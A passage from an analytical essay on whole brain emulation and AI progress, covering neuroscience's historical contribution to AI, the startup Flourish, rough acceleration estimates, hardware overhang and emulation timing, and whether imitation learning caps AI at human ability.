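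From this, the memo's author puts neuroscience's contribution, generously, at 20% over the whole history of the field, about 5% over the past 15 years, and close to nothing in the past five. The arithmetic is informal, but giving half credit for each weak connection produces similar figures, about 22% for the whole list and 8% for the items since 2011. Spending also suggests a low figure. The world spends $100–200 billion a year on AI research and development, and $2–4 billion on basic neuroscience relevant to computation. If neuroscience contributed far more than its share of the money, AI companies would be making an enormous mistake by not moving tens of billions into it. The author concedes that they may well neglect speculative research, but they would have to be neglecting it on a huge scale.

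A sceptic might caution against relying too heavily on the count, since it gives the idea of a neural network the same weight as a slightly better optimiser, and most of the list would not exist without that idea. Using the count as a forecast is a larger problem. The critic of emulation research accepts that AI has gained little from the study of the brain, but attributes this to neuroscience being hard and not having got very far, which has left little for AI to use.

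The examples fit that explanation. AI borrowed from the visual cortex something that Hubel and Wiesel could find with electrodes around 1960. According to the memo, nobody has tried to learn the full update rules for a single type of neuron. The history therefore contains no instance of the transfer that the critic most fears, and it is better evidence of what another decade of ordinary neuroscience would do for AI than of what a successful attempt to measure learning would do.

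### Flourish and the "core algorithm"

One company, Flourish, is trying to make such a transfer on purpose. It raised $500 million in June 2026 at a $2.5 billion valuation, with about a fifth of the money from Jeff Bezos, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). Its founders are Thomas Reardon, a neuroscientist who earlier played a key role in developing Internet Explorer, and Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive. Bloomberg's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) cited unnamed sources for the same valuation in April, before the talks were complete.

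Flourish plans to run its own neuroscience laboratory with electron microscopes and to focus on cortical columns, small groups of neurons that many researchers think are a basic unit of processing in the cortex. It hopes to find the algorithm that the columns carry out and write it into software, which would be a pure form of brain-like AI.

The plan has a precedent. *Flourish AI*, a company profile on the jobs site Simplify, quotes an investor who helped found the company as saying that its concept came from MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks). This US intelligence community research programme paid for the map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. The map has been very useful to neuroscientists, but so far it is much better known than any machine intelligence to come out of the programme.

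Reardon wants a synthetic brain that runs on 50 watts or less, according to bb.lv's *Владелец 219-миллиардного состояния Безос создает искусственный мозг* (2026). The company estimates that a server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as a human brain, which works out to roughly 600 watts, so the target is about a twelfth of what one card uses. The company also promised investors continual learning, in which a model keeps learning while people use it. It hopes to put such a model on consumer devices fairly soon, and is working on a memory system that would reduce the data needed for training.

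None of this has produced a published result. According to bb.lv, Flourish acknowledges that it has nothing to show yet but hopes to present several models before long. SiliconANGLE says the company expects a breakthrough within five years. Most public information comes from a single Wired article, which the other outlets repeat. The size of the investment is also weak evidence for the company's approach, since Bezos reportedly committed his first $50 million after a short Zoom presentation.

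The critic cites Flourish as a sign that AI developers would be quick to use helpful findings about the brain. But the company also slightly weakens the case against emulation research. If a well-funded company is already looking for the brain's learning algorithm, others might soon have found it anyway, even if an emulation project found it first.

### Would $100 million bring AI forward by a day?

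The memo's appendix also contains the only numerical estimate of how much emulation research would speed up AI. By this estimate, spending $100 million on emulation before AGI would make AGI arrive about one day sooner. The author calls the appendices, most of which Claude wrote, less polished than the main text, so the reasoning behind the estimate deserves more attention than the figure.

Suppose AGI is $T$ years away, and let $F_1$ be the fraction by which neuroscience speeds up AI progress. Neuroscience as a whole then brings AGI forward by about $F_1T$ years. If the world spends $N$ dollars a year on the relevant neuroscience, an extra investment of $I$ dollars adds a fraction $I/(NT)$ to what it spends over the period. Multiplying the two gives

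$$\text{time saved} = F_1T \times \frac{I}{NT} = F_1\,\frac{I}{N}\ \text{years}.$$

The date of AGI does not affect the result, because a later date gives neuroscience more time to help but also makes $100 million a smaller share of the total.

| Case | Neuroscience's contribution, $F_1$ | $100 million as a share of annual spending, $I/N$ | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | 5% | 0.2 days |
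| Central | 3% | 7% | 0.8 days |
| High | 10% | 10% | 4 days |

The appendix labels the last column as an acceleration "per year of AI timeline", which contradicts its algebra. If the label were right, the central estimate would be eight days for an AGI ten years away. The memo is also inconsistent about $N$, which is $1–2 billion here, $2–4 billion in the comparison with AI spending, and $0.5 billion for all basic neuroscience in the main text. But with $F_1$ at 3%, that whole range gives an acceleration of between a quarter of a day and just over two days. By the central estimate, Flourish's $500 million would bring AGI forward by four days.

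Most of the uncertainty is in $F_1$. The author's average is 3%, but the author thinks the single most likely value is zero. The high figure of 10% assumes that neuroscience does nothing for AI in most decades, but has a 20% chance per decade of uncovering something fundamental that AI lacks, saving five years. The author calls this assumption generous.

An average in days describes that picture poorly. At $1.4 billion a year, $100 million is about 0.7% of a decade's spending. If it buys 0.7% of a 20% chance, it has about one chance in 700 of bringing AGI forward by five years, and otherwise it has no effect. The average is 2.6 days, which is not one of the possible outcomes. Anyone worried about existential risk should care about the one chance in 700, which is small but not obviously negligible.

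The calculation also assumes that a dollar spent on emulation is no more useful to AI than an average dollar of neuroscience. The critic would dispute this, and the answer depends on what the money buys. The mouse-brain map that Asimov Press described would reveal very little about how the animal learned. The same sum would buy about a million measurements of the update rules. The human brain has between a hundred and a thousand types of neuron, so that is at least a thousand measurements for each. Researchers used about a hundred recordings to work out the classic curves relating the timing of signals to changes in a synapse. If such a measurement programme were ten times as likely per dollar as average neuroscience to find the missing idea, the odds would improve to about one in 70 and the average saving would rise to 26 days.

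The estimate of "about a day" is for one $100 million grant spent on average neuroscience. A human emulation would cost far more, and the critic's argument is about the whole effort. At $10 billion, the formula gives 78 days with the central $F_1$ and about nine months with the high one. These figures are rough at best, because $10 billion would add about 70% to a decade of relevant neuroscience, and later money would probably achieve less than earlier money. Still, the estimate for a single grant should not reassure anyone about a full-scale programme to learn the update rules.

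### How fast AI is speeding up without the brain

Even a saving of several months should be weighed against the time AI companies could save by using AI tools in their own research. If those tools made research 10% faster, each year of use would bring later progress forward by more than a month, which is over forty times the memo's central estimate for the whole $100 million.

The actual gain is hard to measure, and most of the figures come from AI companies. In June 2026 Anthropic said its model Claude was writing about 80% of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The Decoder's headline, *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, gives a higher share. Writing code is only part of research, and human review of that code has become the new bottleneck.

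*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects further evidence. The amount of code each Anthropic engineer adds per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In a comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, did better than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the models of 2025. Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive, which the economists think is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months, but this growth is hard to interpret without the starting share.

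Cunningham and colleagues then ask whether the feedback is strong enough for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in staff or chips, which is their version of the condition for an explosion. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Their condition is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

- the return to research, meaning how fast algorithms improve relative to how fast research effort grows, which they put at 1 because both have roughly tripled each year;
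- the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the index;
- the number of points gained from a given proportional improvement in algorithms, which is about 6.5 on a logarithmic scale.

The middle number therefore has to exceed $1/6.5$, or about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. If productivity really has quadrupled since then, it has grown by about 9% per point, because $1.09^{16}$ is roughly 4. Meeting the threshold would have required a ninefold gain. The economists conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but is getting stronger.

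Different inputs could strengthen or reverse that conclusion. A true gain of 2 times would mean only about 4% per point. But one estimate they cite is that algorithms improve tenfold a year, not threefold. With everything else unchanged, that would roughly double the return to research and lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% figure. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold again.

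Whether or not conventional AI is close to a self-sustaining acceleration, it has come this far with almost no recent help from neuroscience. Brain research would make a large difference only if it supplied something that conventional AI research is bad at finding.

### What the brain could still supply

AI is best at improving things it can test quickly, so Cunningham and colleagues expect spurts of progress that then stall because of the kind of bottleneck Thorstad described. If automated researchers can improve only half of the training process, they can at best halve its cost.

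The economists say automated research might fail to improve the ability to learn efficiently in a new environment, or vaguer qualities such as research taste. They say a solution might be an algorithm that learns from few examples and keeps updating a model's weights while people use it. Human brains can learn from few examples and keep learning as they work, and Flourish is pursuing both abilities.

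Learning from few examples would matter because data may be what limits AI. A child hears something like 100 million words by early adolescence, while developers train large language models on trillions. The comparison overstates the child's efficiency, because the child also sees and touches things and inherits a brain shaped by evolution, but the gap is still very large. A learning rule that closed even part of it would make AI better at subjects where little data exists. If it also reduced the computing each experiment needs, it would ease the shortage of computing for research. Continual learning would help with the research itself. An automated researcher with fixed weights can keep notes on a failed experiment, but it cannot improve its judgement through months of practice as a doctoral student does.

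Lower power consumption, the goal Flourish talks about most, seems less important here. It would let the same power station run more copies of a model, a useful one-time gain, but the copies would be no better at the work AI now does badly.

The brain proves that sample-efficient learning is possible, but studying the brain is not the only way to find an algorithm for it. Cunningham and colleagues raise the possibility that a narrow system built to do well on benchmarks could discover one by itself. Engineers found temporal-difference learning before anyone had recognised it in the brain, and the same could happen with sample-efficient learning.

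Koene's foundation, Carboncopies, takes the opposite view. It argues that if AGI has not arrived by the time a computing cluster costs between $100 billion and $1 trillion, building larger ones will cost more than hiring human researchers. Progress would then depend on new insights, which "may very well have to come from the human brain". The foundation has an interest in that conclusion, and it overlooks the cheaper algorithms that automated research might find in the meantime. The Decoder reports that Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because it sees no sign of the trend flattening, though Anthropic has an interest too.

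If progress did stall because AI lacked a better way to learn, finding one in the brain would be worth far more than the memo's 3%. A company that found one would also struggle to keep it secret, especially if it had shipped the result on consumer devices.

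## What would make an emulation-led explosion sudden

If the brain gave AI developers a better learning method, or if they completed an emulation, the pace of what followed would depend partly on how many chips were available to run it. An explosion that started in 2060 and took six months would leave less time to correct mistakes than one that started in 2035 and took twenty years. Some researchers think a later start makes a sudden explosion more likely, and that emulation would therefore be safer if it came soon.

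### Which ingredient comes last

Emulation requires a way to scan brains, models of how neurons respond and change, and enough computing power. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, an interview with the science journalist John Horgan, Hanson says he thinks engineers need only understand how each type of cell processes signals, not why those signals add up to thought. Which of the three requirements is met last affects how much warning people get and how many emulations can run at the start.

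An emulation-led explosion would be least sudden if computing power were the last requirement to be met. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, expects plenty of warning in this case, because researchers would already be running emulations of smaller animals while a human brain was still too big for any computer they could afford. The first human emulation would take up its builders' whole computer, so a second would have to wait for more chips or cheaper ones.

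Workers might still find the change abrupt. In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, Hanson calls emulation an all-or-nothing technology that substitutes closely for a person once it works, and he expects emulations to displace almost all human workers over a short period. If computing is the bottleneck, though, everyone can watch the price fall. By the 2026 memo's figures, an hour of emulated work would cost at least 40 times as much as an hour of a senior professional's work. If computing costs halved every two years, closing that gap would take more than a decade.

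If scanning is the last required technology to arrive, the warning signs are different. Scanning a human brain within a year would take thousands of microscopes, which would be hard to hide, and Sandberg treats the task as an engineering project of about ten years. But by the time the first scan was finished, there might already be enough chips to run many copies, all of one person or a few people. It would then be easy to assemble Shulman's teams of copies with shared aims.

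An emulation-led explosion would be most sudden if neuron models were the last ingredient to arrive, because a laboratory could work out the missing update rules when scanned brains and powerful computers already existed. Sandberg points out that this breakthrough could come after years without progress, when society had stopped paying attention to the field.

According to *OpenWorm and differential technological development*, a 2014 online discussion, Hanson's blog post "Bad Emulation Advance" argues for promoting research on cell modelling, ideally at the expense of research on faster computers. Both changes would make computing more likely to come last. Choosing which technologies to speed up or slow down according to their effect on risk is called differential technological development. The person who started the discussion had pledged $250 to OpenWorm, an open project to simulate a roundworm,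 and wondered whether to pledge much more because of Hanson's post.

### How likely is each case?

Sandberg's paper contains the only attempt to put numbers on this. He generated 100,000 imaginary futures. In each, a program picked at random the level of detail an emulation needs, a project budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and a path for the price of computing. Together these fix the date when hardware suffices. The program also picked dates for scanning and for neuroscience, and emulation arrives when the last of them does:

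$$T = \max(T_{\text{hardware}},\, T_{\text{scanning}},\, T_{\text{neuroscience}}).$$

Hardware came last in 56% of these futures, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. When Sandberg used different historical data on computing, neuroscience became the most likely to come last, at 51%, followed by hardware at 32% and scanning at 17%. He warns that the results mostly combine his own guesses.

Sandberg also calculated how many emulations $1 million worth of computing could run on the day emulation arrived. When hardware is the last requirement to be met, the number is between 0.001 and 1, because the project can only just afford one emulation, at a cost of $1 million to $1 billion. When scanning or neuroscience comes last, the number can be far higher. The most tightly clustered half of the results is below 1,000, but the top quarter reaches several billion and the top tenth reaches $10^{16}$.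 These extremes occur when the brain is unexpectedly simple and the breakthrough comes long after computers became powerful enough. Sandberg is unsure how plausible they are.

One of his results seems to contradict the idea that earlier emulation would be gentler. Emulation tends to arrive later in the futures where hardware is the last ingredient to be ready. This is partly because he assumed that serious scanning research would start within thirty years, and partly because some of his hypothetical brains need so much computing that hardware only just becomes good enough. Emulation that is late because brains are very hard to run needn't be sudden. The claim that delay is dangerous applies when the computing required stays the same and something else is holding emulation back.

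### The software-limited singularity

An earlier version of the argument concerned AI in general. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, used "singularity" for roughly what other authors call an intelligence explosion. They began with a forecast that several prominent AI researchers had made:

1. Within a few decades, computing power greater than a human brain's will be cheap.
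2. Once it is cheap, somebody will probably write human-level AI software within two decades.
3. Therefore human-level AI will probably exist before 2060.

Critics usually attack the second step, since having a fast computer doesn't mean anyone knows how to program it. Sandberg's summary of the work, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), gives these critics some support. Computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical gain in machine intelligence. He suggests that progress depends on rare insights and on experiments that must be done in sequence, so ten thousand people working for one year probably can't do what a thousand people could do in ten.

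Shulman and Sandberg then argued that optimists about software should expect an early and fairly gradual explosion, and pessimists a late and sharp one. If software is easy, human-level AI will appear as soon as the largest computers can run it. Little computing power will be left for more copies, so the explosion can at first grow only as fast as hardware improves. If software is hard, computers will keep improving past the point where they could have run a human-level AI. When somebody finds the missing insight, the hardware overhang will immediately allow many copies, or very fast ones. Sandberg thinks it is hard to make a coherent case for an explosion that is both late and smooth.

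The explosion could still be gradual. Chips could stop improving before the software was ready. Software could also improve in many small steps, each using the hardware available at the time, as language models have done.

The hopeful half of the argument also fits emulations better than it fits today's AI. Training a large language model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that has just trained its first human-level model could use the same chips to run many copies. An emulation gets its knowledge from a scan and needs no such training, so if computing power is the last ingredient to become available, the builders of the first emulation would have only enough to run one copy.

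### Counting emulations in the first month

Suppose an emulation needs 20,000 chips, the memo's central estimate, and the leading project's computing power doubles every year. The scans and neuron models might be ready when the project acquires its 20,000th chip, or the neuron models might take ten years longer.

| Years after the project could first run an emulation | Emulations if computing came last | Emulations if the neuron models came ten years later |
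|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 32 | 0 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

In general, if the missing ingredient arrives $D$ years after the hardware and computing doubles every $\tau$ years, the project can start with

$$N = 2^{D/\tau}$$

emulations. Ten years of delay with a two-year doubling time gives 32, and twenty years with a one-year doubling time gives about a million.

At five times human speed, the single emulation would do five months of thinking in its first month, while the 1,024 together would do more than 400 years of thinking in their first month.

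Both futures have the same number of emulations in year ten, but with the overhang, people lose the ten years in which they could have studied one emulation, then two, then four, and passed laws about them while they were still rare.

It is less clear whether a thousand emulations would set off an intelligence explosion. By the earlier arithmetic, each one does about as much thinking as 20 full-time researchers. In a field with 5,000 human researchers, one emulation adds 0.4% to the workforce. A thousand make the workforce five times as large, and if $\lambda$ is 0.6, research goes about 2.7 times faster, which is a sudden speedup but not an intelligence explosion.

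The larger difference is in how much the next efficiency gain adds to the research workforce. Suppose engineers find a way to run each emulation on half as many chips. A project with one emulation can now run two, which adds little to the field's total workforce. A project with 1,024 can run 2,048, and the total workforce almost doubles. The overhang means that emulations do most of the research from the beginning, so the feedback can start at once. But because the overhang doesn't change $r$, it can't turn a loop that fades into one that sustains itself.

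A shortage of computing for experiments could still slow emulated researchers down. In one pessimistic calculation from Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up AI software progress only about thirtyfold. But this limit applies to the present stock of computing, and a future with a large overhang would have more chips for experiments as well.

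### The case for an early start

*Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) asks whether emulation has predictable features that could make it catastrophic, and whether any policy could make it safer. It concludes that the danger probably depends on the order in which the preceding research happens. Eckersley and Sandberg broadly think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. In the example above, a two-year delay in neuron models would lead to the release of four emulations, while a ten-year delay would lead to the release of 1,024.

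They also suggest, with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations would then exist at the start. If laboratories had scanned many people by the time the neuron models worked, the first emulations could be a varied group instead of a thousand copies of one person. Such a group would find it harder to act as a single faction, which could make a larger starting population safer even if the fear is a sudden change.

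This suggestion fits badly with the rest of the case for haste. Scanning first leaves the neuron models until last, which gives the least warning and possibly the largest overhang, whereas Hanson advises hurrying the models. A project could reconcile the two by scanning early and then finishing the models while computing power was still scarce, but nobody knows how to finish them that quickly.

Imaging a varied population of a few dozen people would also cost over $100 billion, even at the memo's lower estimate of $4 billion per brain. Early scans might miss molecules that later turned out to matter. Eckersley and Sandberg say the prediction depends on the scenario, and the later cost estimates make the favourable scenario look less likely.

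### Stolen computing and open code

The number of emulations that can run depends on who can get access to chips, as well as on how many chips exist. Eckersley and Sandberg therefore think that much of the risk depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if the owners of computers can effectively control who uses their processing time, but it is more likely to destabilise relations between states if processing time is easy to steal. A government or gang with a single emulation could then run many copies of it on other people's machines, without paying for chips or waiting for anyone to build them.

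Eckersley and Sandberg's view of openness also depends on whether people can secure the computers that run emulations. If they can, publishing the technology would make it safer, but if computers are deeply and unavoidably insecure, publishing it may make it more dangerous. Eckersley and Sandberg find some reason to think that security is achievable, so they tentatively favour open scientific methods and free, open-source software.

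In the 2014 discussion, OpenWorm's coordinator argues for openness. He expects somebody to do this work eventually, and if the public doesn't pay for it, private owners probably will and keep the results to themselves. He prefers to spread the power around to protect against tyranny. That reasoning works as long as each group can run only as many emulations as it can pay for. But if thieves can steal the chips, open code lets any of them run emulations too.

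The memo's hardware estimates are mostly reassuring about the theft of early emulations. An emulation's 20,000 chips would have to exchange results constantly, so a thief couldn't run it on hacked home computers. The thief would need a large data centre, whose owners would probably notice. Stealing the emulation would also be slow. An emulation that filled the chips' memory would take up about 1.6 petabytes, which would take around 15 days to copy at 10 gigabits a second.

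These protections would weaken as engineers made emulations smaller. They also don't protect the update rules, which might fill only a few pages. Publishing the rules would let rival emulation projects start on more equal terms, but it would also give everyone building brain-like AI the same starting point.

### What today's chips change

The advice to hurry dates from a time when computing power seemed likely to be one of the main obstacles. It probably no longer is for a single emulation. The memo's upper estimate of 40,000 chips is a tiny fraction of the 100 million it projects worldwide by the end of 2027, and AI companies are buying those chips for other purposes. Sufficient computing power could still come last if an emulation had to track the chemistry inside cells, which the 2008 roadmap projected would not be feasible until 2044. Otherwise, the gentlest order of events, in which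 computing power comes last, may already be impossible.

The high price still limits an explosion. Renting the 20,000 chips needed for one emulation costs about $350 million a year, so $1 million would run only about 0.003 of an emulation for that long. This is within the range that Sandberg found when hardware comes last. There is no overhang yet in terms of price, but there is one in the number of chips, because the world now buys far more computing than Sandberg's upper limit of a billion-dollar project. All the chips expected by the end of 2027 could run about 5,000 emulations at once. Their owners would have to turn away paying customers, which a company would be reluctant to do but a government might order.

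Because present hardware limits an emulation to about five times human speed, an overhang would produce many emulations rather than extremely fast ones. Specialised chips might raise that limit. One participant in the OpenWorm discussion suggests that manufacturers would design such chips if simulating cells became a major use of computers. Another replies that simulation would first have to become common enough to justify the expense, and that specialised chips would make the software harder to change. If the chips arrived a few years after the first emulation, they could cause a second jump, even if computing power had been the last prerequisite for emulation to arrive.

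Eckersley and Sandberg's main claim still holds, because the stock of chips is growing. If the stock doubled every two years, 1% of it could run 50 emulations in 2027 and about 50,000 in 2047. Neuron models that arrived in 2047 would therefore have a much more sudden effect than the same models would today.

### Hurrying emulation or slowing other AI

The advice to hurry emulation conflicts with the advice to avoid helping other AI. Neuron models, and especially their update rules, are the ingredient furthest behind, so anyone who wants emulation to arrive before the stock of chips grows much larger should fund research on those rules. But the rules are also the part of an emulation that AI developers would find most useful, and *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* implies that nobody should look for them.

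People noticed the conflict early. In the OpenWorm discussion, one participant argues that cell simulation would lead to a very gradual transition, and that starting sooner would make it even more gradual because the simulations would have to run on weaker hardware. The person who started the discussion replies that a gradual transition to brain-like AI could still end badly if such AI is hard to control, comparing it to a weapon that grows steadily more powerful and sometimes fires in a random direction. Another participant concludes that the difficulty of the question is a reason to give the money to something else.

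Sandberg considered the leak to AI developers in *Why early singularities are softer*. If a lack of insights was holding AI back, and emulation research supplied them early, the resulting AI would arrive while hardware was still scarce. He thought this would be a relatively good outcome, because the explosion would be slower and people would have more time to make the machines safe. Wiley similarly argues in the 2019 workshop report that people can deal with the dangers of AI more easily if they face them at an earlier stage, when AI is more manageable.

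That was a reasonable view in 2010, but hardware is no longer scarce for this kind of AI. If the memo's figure of $10^{15}$ operations a second for the brain's cognitive work is right, one H100 could come close to running a brain-like AI. The chips expected by the end of 2027 could then run tens of millions of copies, compared with about 5,000 emulations. The true number could be far lower, since the estimate is very uncertain and developers would have to train the system first. But the hardware overhang would be much larger for a leaked learning rule than for a finished emulation. Hurrying the research might make emulations arrive more gradually and brain-like AI arrive more suddenly.

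The case for haste is stronger if somebody is going to find the learning rule anyway. Each year of delay then adds chips, so a late discovery is more abrupt than an early one. People who expect treaties to hold back dangerous AI for decades have more reason to wait, but only if they can use the time well and the treaties also limit chips. A moratorium that stopped AI research while factories kept making chips would build up the overhang that Shulman and Sandberg feared. Sandberg mentioned slowing the improvement of computers as a possible precaution, but asked who would want to do it.

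A moratorium on both would also make the first emulations few and expensive for as long as it lasted, because it would limit the supply of chips. They would be much less likely to start a sudden explosion, but they could do correspondingly less of the safety research their supporters want from them.

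## Does imitating human behaviour carry the same risk?

Imitating human behaviour requires only records of what people say and do, which developers already have in enormous quantities. It doesn't require brain scans or update rules. If imitation could produce a machine that does research as well as people, an intelligence explosion could start without further progress in neuroscience.

### How prediction becomes imitation

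A large language model starts out as a predictor. Developers take text that people wrote, split it into tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjust the model so that each token becomes less surprising given the ones before it. For a text $x_1, \dots, x_n$, training reduces

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns to the next token. On average, this quantity is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often people continue the text in each way. If 70% of writers in some situation would apologise and 30% would make an excuse, the best predictor assigns those probabilities. Drawing tokens at random from the predictions then turns the predictor into an imitator, which apologises about as often as people do. It also makes people's mistakes about as often as they do, because a model that always wrote the right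 answer would be bad at predicting careless writers.

Companies then usually apply reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A common version adds a penalty for moving away from the original imitator, $\pi_0$. If $R(y)$ is the score of an answer $y$ and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best compromise between the two is

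$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose the imitator solves a problem once in 100 attempts. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. With $\beta = 1$, the success rate rises only to 2.7%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of a correct answer increase about 22,000 times, and the model succeeds more than 99% of the time, even if no person is that reliable.

Training can't directly reward an answer that the imitator would almost never give, because that answer is unlikely to come up. But practice on easier problems can make success on harder ones more likely, and after many rounds the model may use methods that are rare or absent in human text. A modern language model therefore learns partly by imitating people and partly by trial and error.

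### Centaur and the prediction of choices

The most ambitious attempt to imitate human choices is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, published in Nature. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, including gambling, memory and learning tasks, with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. They trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict each choice from the instructions and everything the participant had done so far.

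The researchers tested Centaur on participants whose data they had left out of training. It predicted their choices better than the original Llama, and in nearly every experiment it also beat the specialised models that psychologists had designed for the task. On average, it assigned participants' actual choices a probability about 14% higher than the specialised models did. It still outperformed Llama when the researchers changed the story around a familiar task, added a third option to a two-option task, or used logical reasoning problems unlike anything in the training set.

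These results show that one model can predict many kinds of simple human choice, but they are much weaker evidence that Centaur reaches its predictions the way people make their choices. Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) report in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that it could recall up to 256 digits in a short-term memory test, where people typically manage about seven. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) replaced some tasks' instructions with an order to always give one particular answer. Centaur's predictions got worse but still often matched what participants had chosen under the original instructions. Centaur had apparently learned to use statistical clues in the record of choices without needing to understand the task.

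Another criticism is that Centaur can predict a participant's next choice without being able to produce a whole session as a person would. It normally sees the participant's real choices up to that point, which reveal a lot about their strategy. When Namazova and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, had it generate entire sessions by itself, its behaviour departed from the human pattern. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, Centaur is at best an imperfect simulation of people in short experiments.

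Whether imitating people could speed up an intelligence explosion depends as much on which tasks are imitated as on how accurately. The people Centaur imitates mostly made quick decisions that needed no expertise. A perfect imitation of their behaviour on these tasks would reproduce their biases and lapses of attention, but it could not design a better AI.

### Simulating particular people

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to imitate individuals. An AI interviewer spoke with each of 1,052 Americans for two hours about their lives and opinions. The researchers then gave each transcript to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and told it to answer questions as that person would. The participants answered the same questions themselves, and again two weeks later so the researchers could measure how consistent their answers were.

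On the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, the simulations matched about 69% of the participants' answers. The participants matched 81% of their own earlier answers, so the simulations were about 85% as accurate as the participants. Simulations given only a person's demographic details reached 71% by the same measure, so the interview added about 14 percentage points. The interview-based simulations were less accurate at predicting people's behaviour in economic games.

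Later work was less encouraging. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) simulated people who had each answered more than 500 questions, then compared each simulation's answers with the real person's in 19 new studies. The correlation between the two averaged only about 0.2, and answers varied less between simulations than between people.

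Neither study tested whether a simulation could do its subject's job. If someone interviewed Alec Radford for two hours, the resulting simulation might express his opinions about AI research convincingly. But the interview would capture very little of what makes him a good researcher, so any research ability the simulation had would come almost entirely from the underlying language model.

### Does imitation level off at human ability?

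Some people would find it reassuring if imitation could only ever reach the human level. The argument for this goes roughly as follows:

1. A machine that learns by copying people has no examples of better-than-human work to copy.
2. Its ability will therefore rise toward the human level and stop there.
3. An intelligence explosion requires machines that are better than people at improving machines.
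4. Therefore AI that developers build by imitation will stall before an explosion, or at least give people time to prepare.

An experiment with the game of Go provides some support for the second step. In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, Silver and colleagues (2017) at DeepMind trained one network to predict the moves of human experts and another by having it play against itself. The self-taught network was worse at predicting professionals' moves, but within a day it played better than the imitator. Its success also shows that developers who have a reliable way to score results can get past the limit by training for the score instead of imitating people.

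A model that only imitates people can outperform the individuals it copies, because it pools what many people know. Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a model on chess games between players rated no higher than 1000, which is roughly beginner level. When the model always played the move it predicted as most probable, instead of sampling moves according to their probability, it reached a rating of about 1500. Suppose players in some position find the best move 40% of the time and otherwise choose evenly among six worse ones. Each worse move then gets only 10%, so a model that always picks the most popular move will play the best one. This works only when people make different mistakes, so pooling would not correct an error that nearly everyone makes. The researchers also trained a model on games by players rated up to 1500, and it did not surpass them in the same way.

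Predicting text can also be harder than producing it. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, imagines a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers and then the primes. Whoever wrote the list only had to multiply, but a perfect predictor would have to factor each product, which is far beyond any person's ability when the primes are large. Real models don't do this, and Yudkowsky doesn't expect them to. The example shows only that training a model to predict human text does not in itself limit the model to human ability.

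The third step leaves out speed and copying. A model that writes 100 tokens a second can produce a 5,000-word paper in just over a minute, and many copies of it can run as soon as training ends. By a common rule of thumb, training on a token takes about three times as much computation as generating one. A model that trained for three months on 15 trillion tokens could therefore generate 45 trillion in the next three months on the same chips, enough for about 580,000 copies producing ten tokens a second each. If generating text used the chips only a tenth as efficiently as training, there would still be about 58,000 copies. In the growth equation for software research, $L$ can still rise as the software improves even if each copy's ability has a ceiling, so the ceiling doesn't prevent an explosion if $r$ is above 1 and the copies can do all the necessary work.

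The argument is strongest for work that nobody can score quickly, such as choosing a research direction. Developers have to rely more on human examples for this work, and a model might not develop much better judgement than the people it learned from. That could slow an intelligence explosion, but it would be unwise to depend on it, because even a workforce with ordinary judgement could make rapid progress if it were large and fast enough.

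### Reproducing knowledge and reproducing discovery

Byrnes distinguishes what a brain knows from how it works out something new, and he applies this distinction to imitation. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, he argues that a model can learn to imitate a person at one moment but not the process by which that person changes over months. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* reports a growing sense that this ability, called continual learning, is one of the areas where AI lags furthest behind people.

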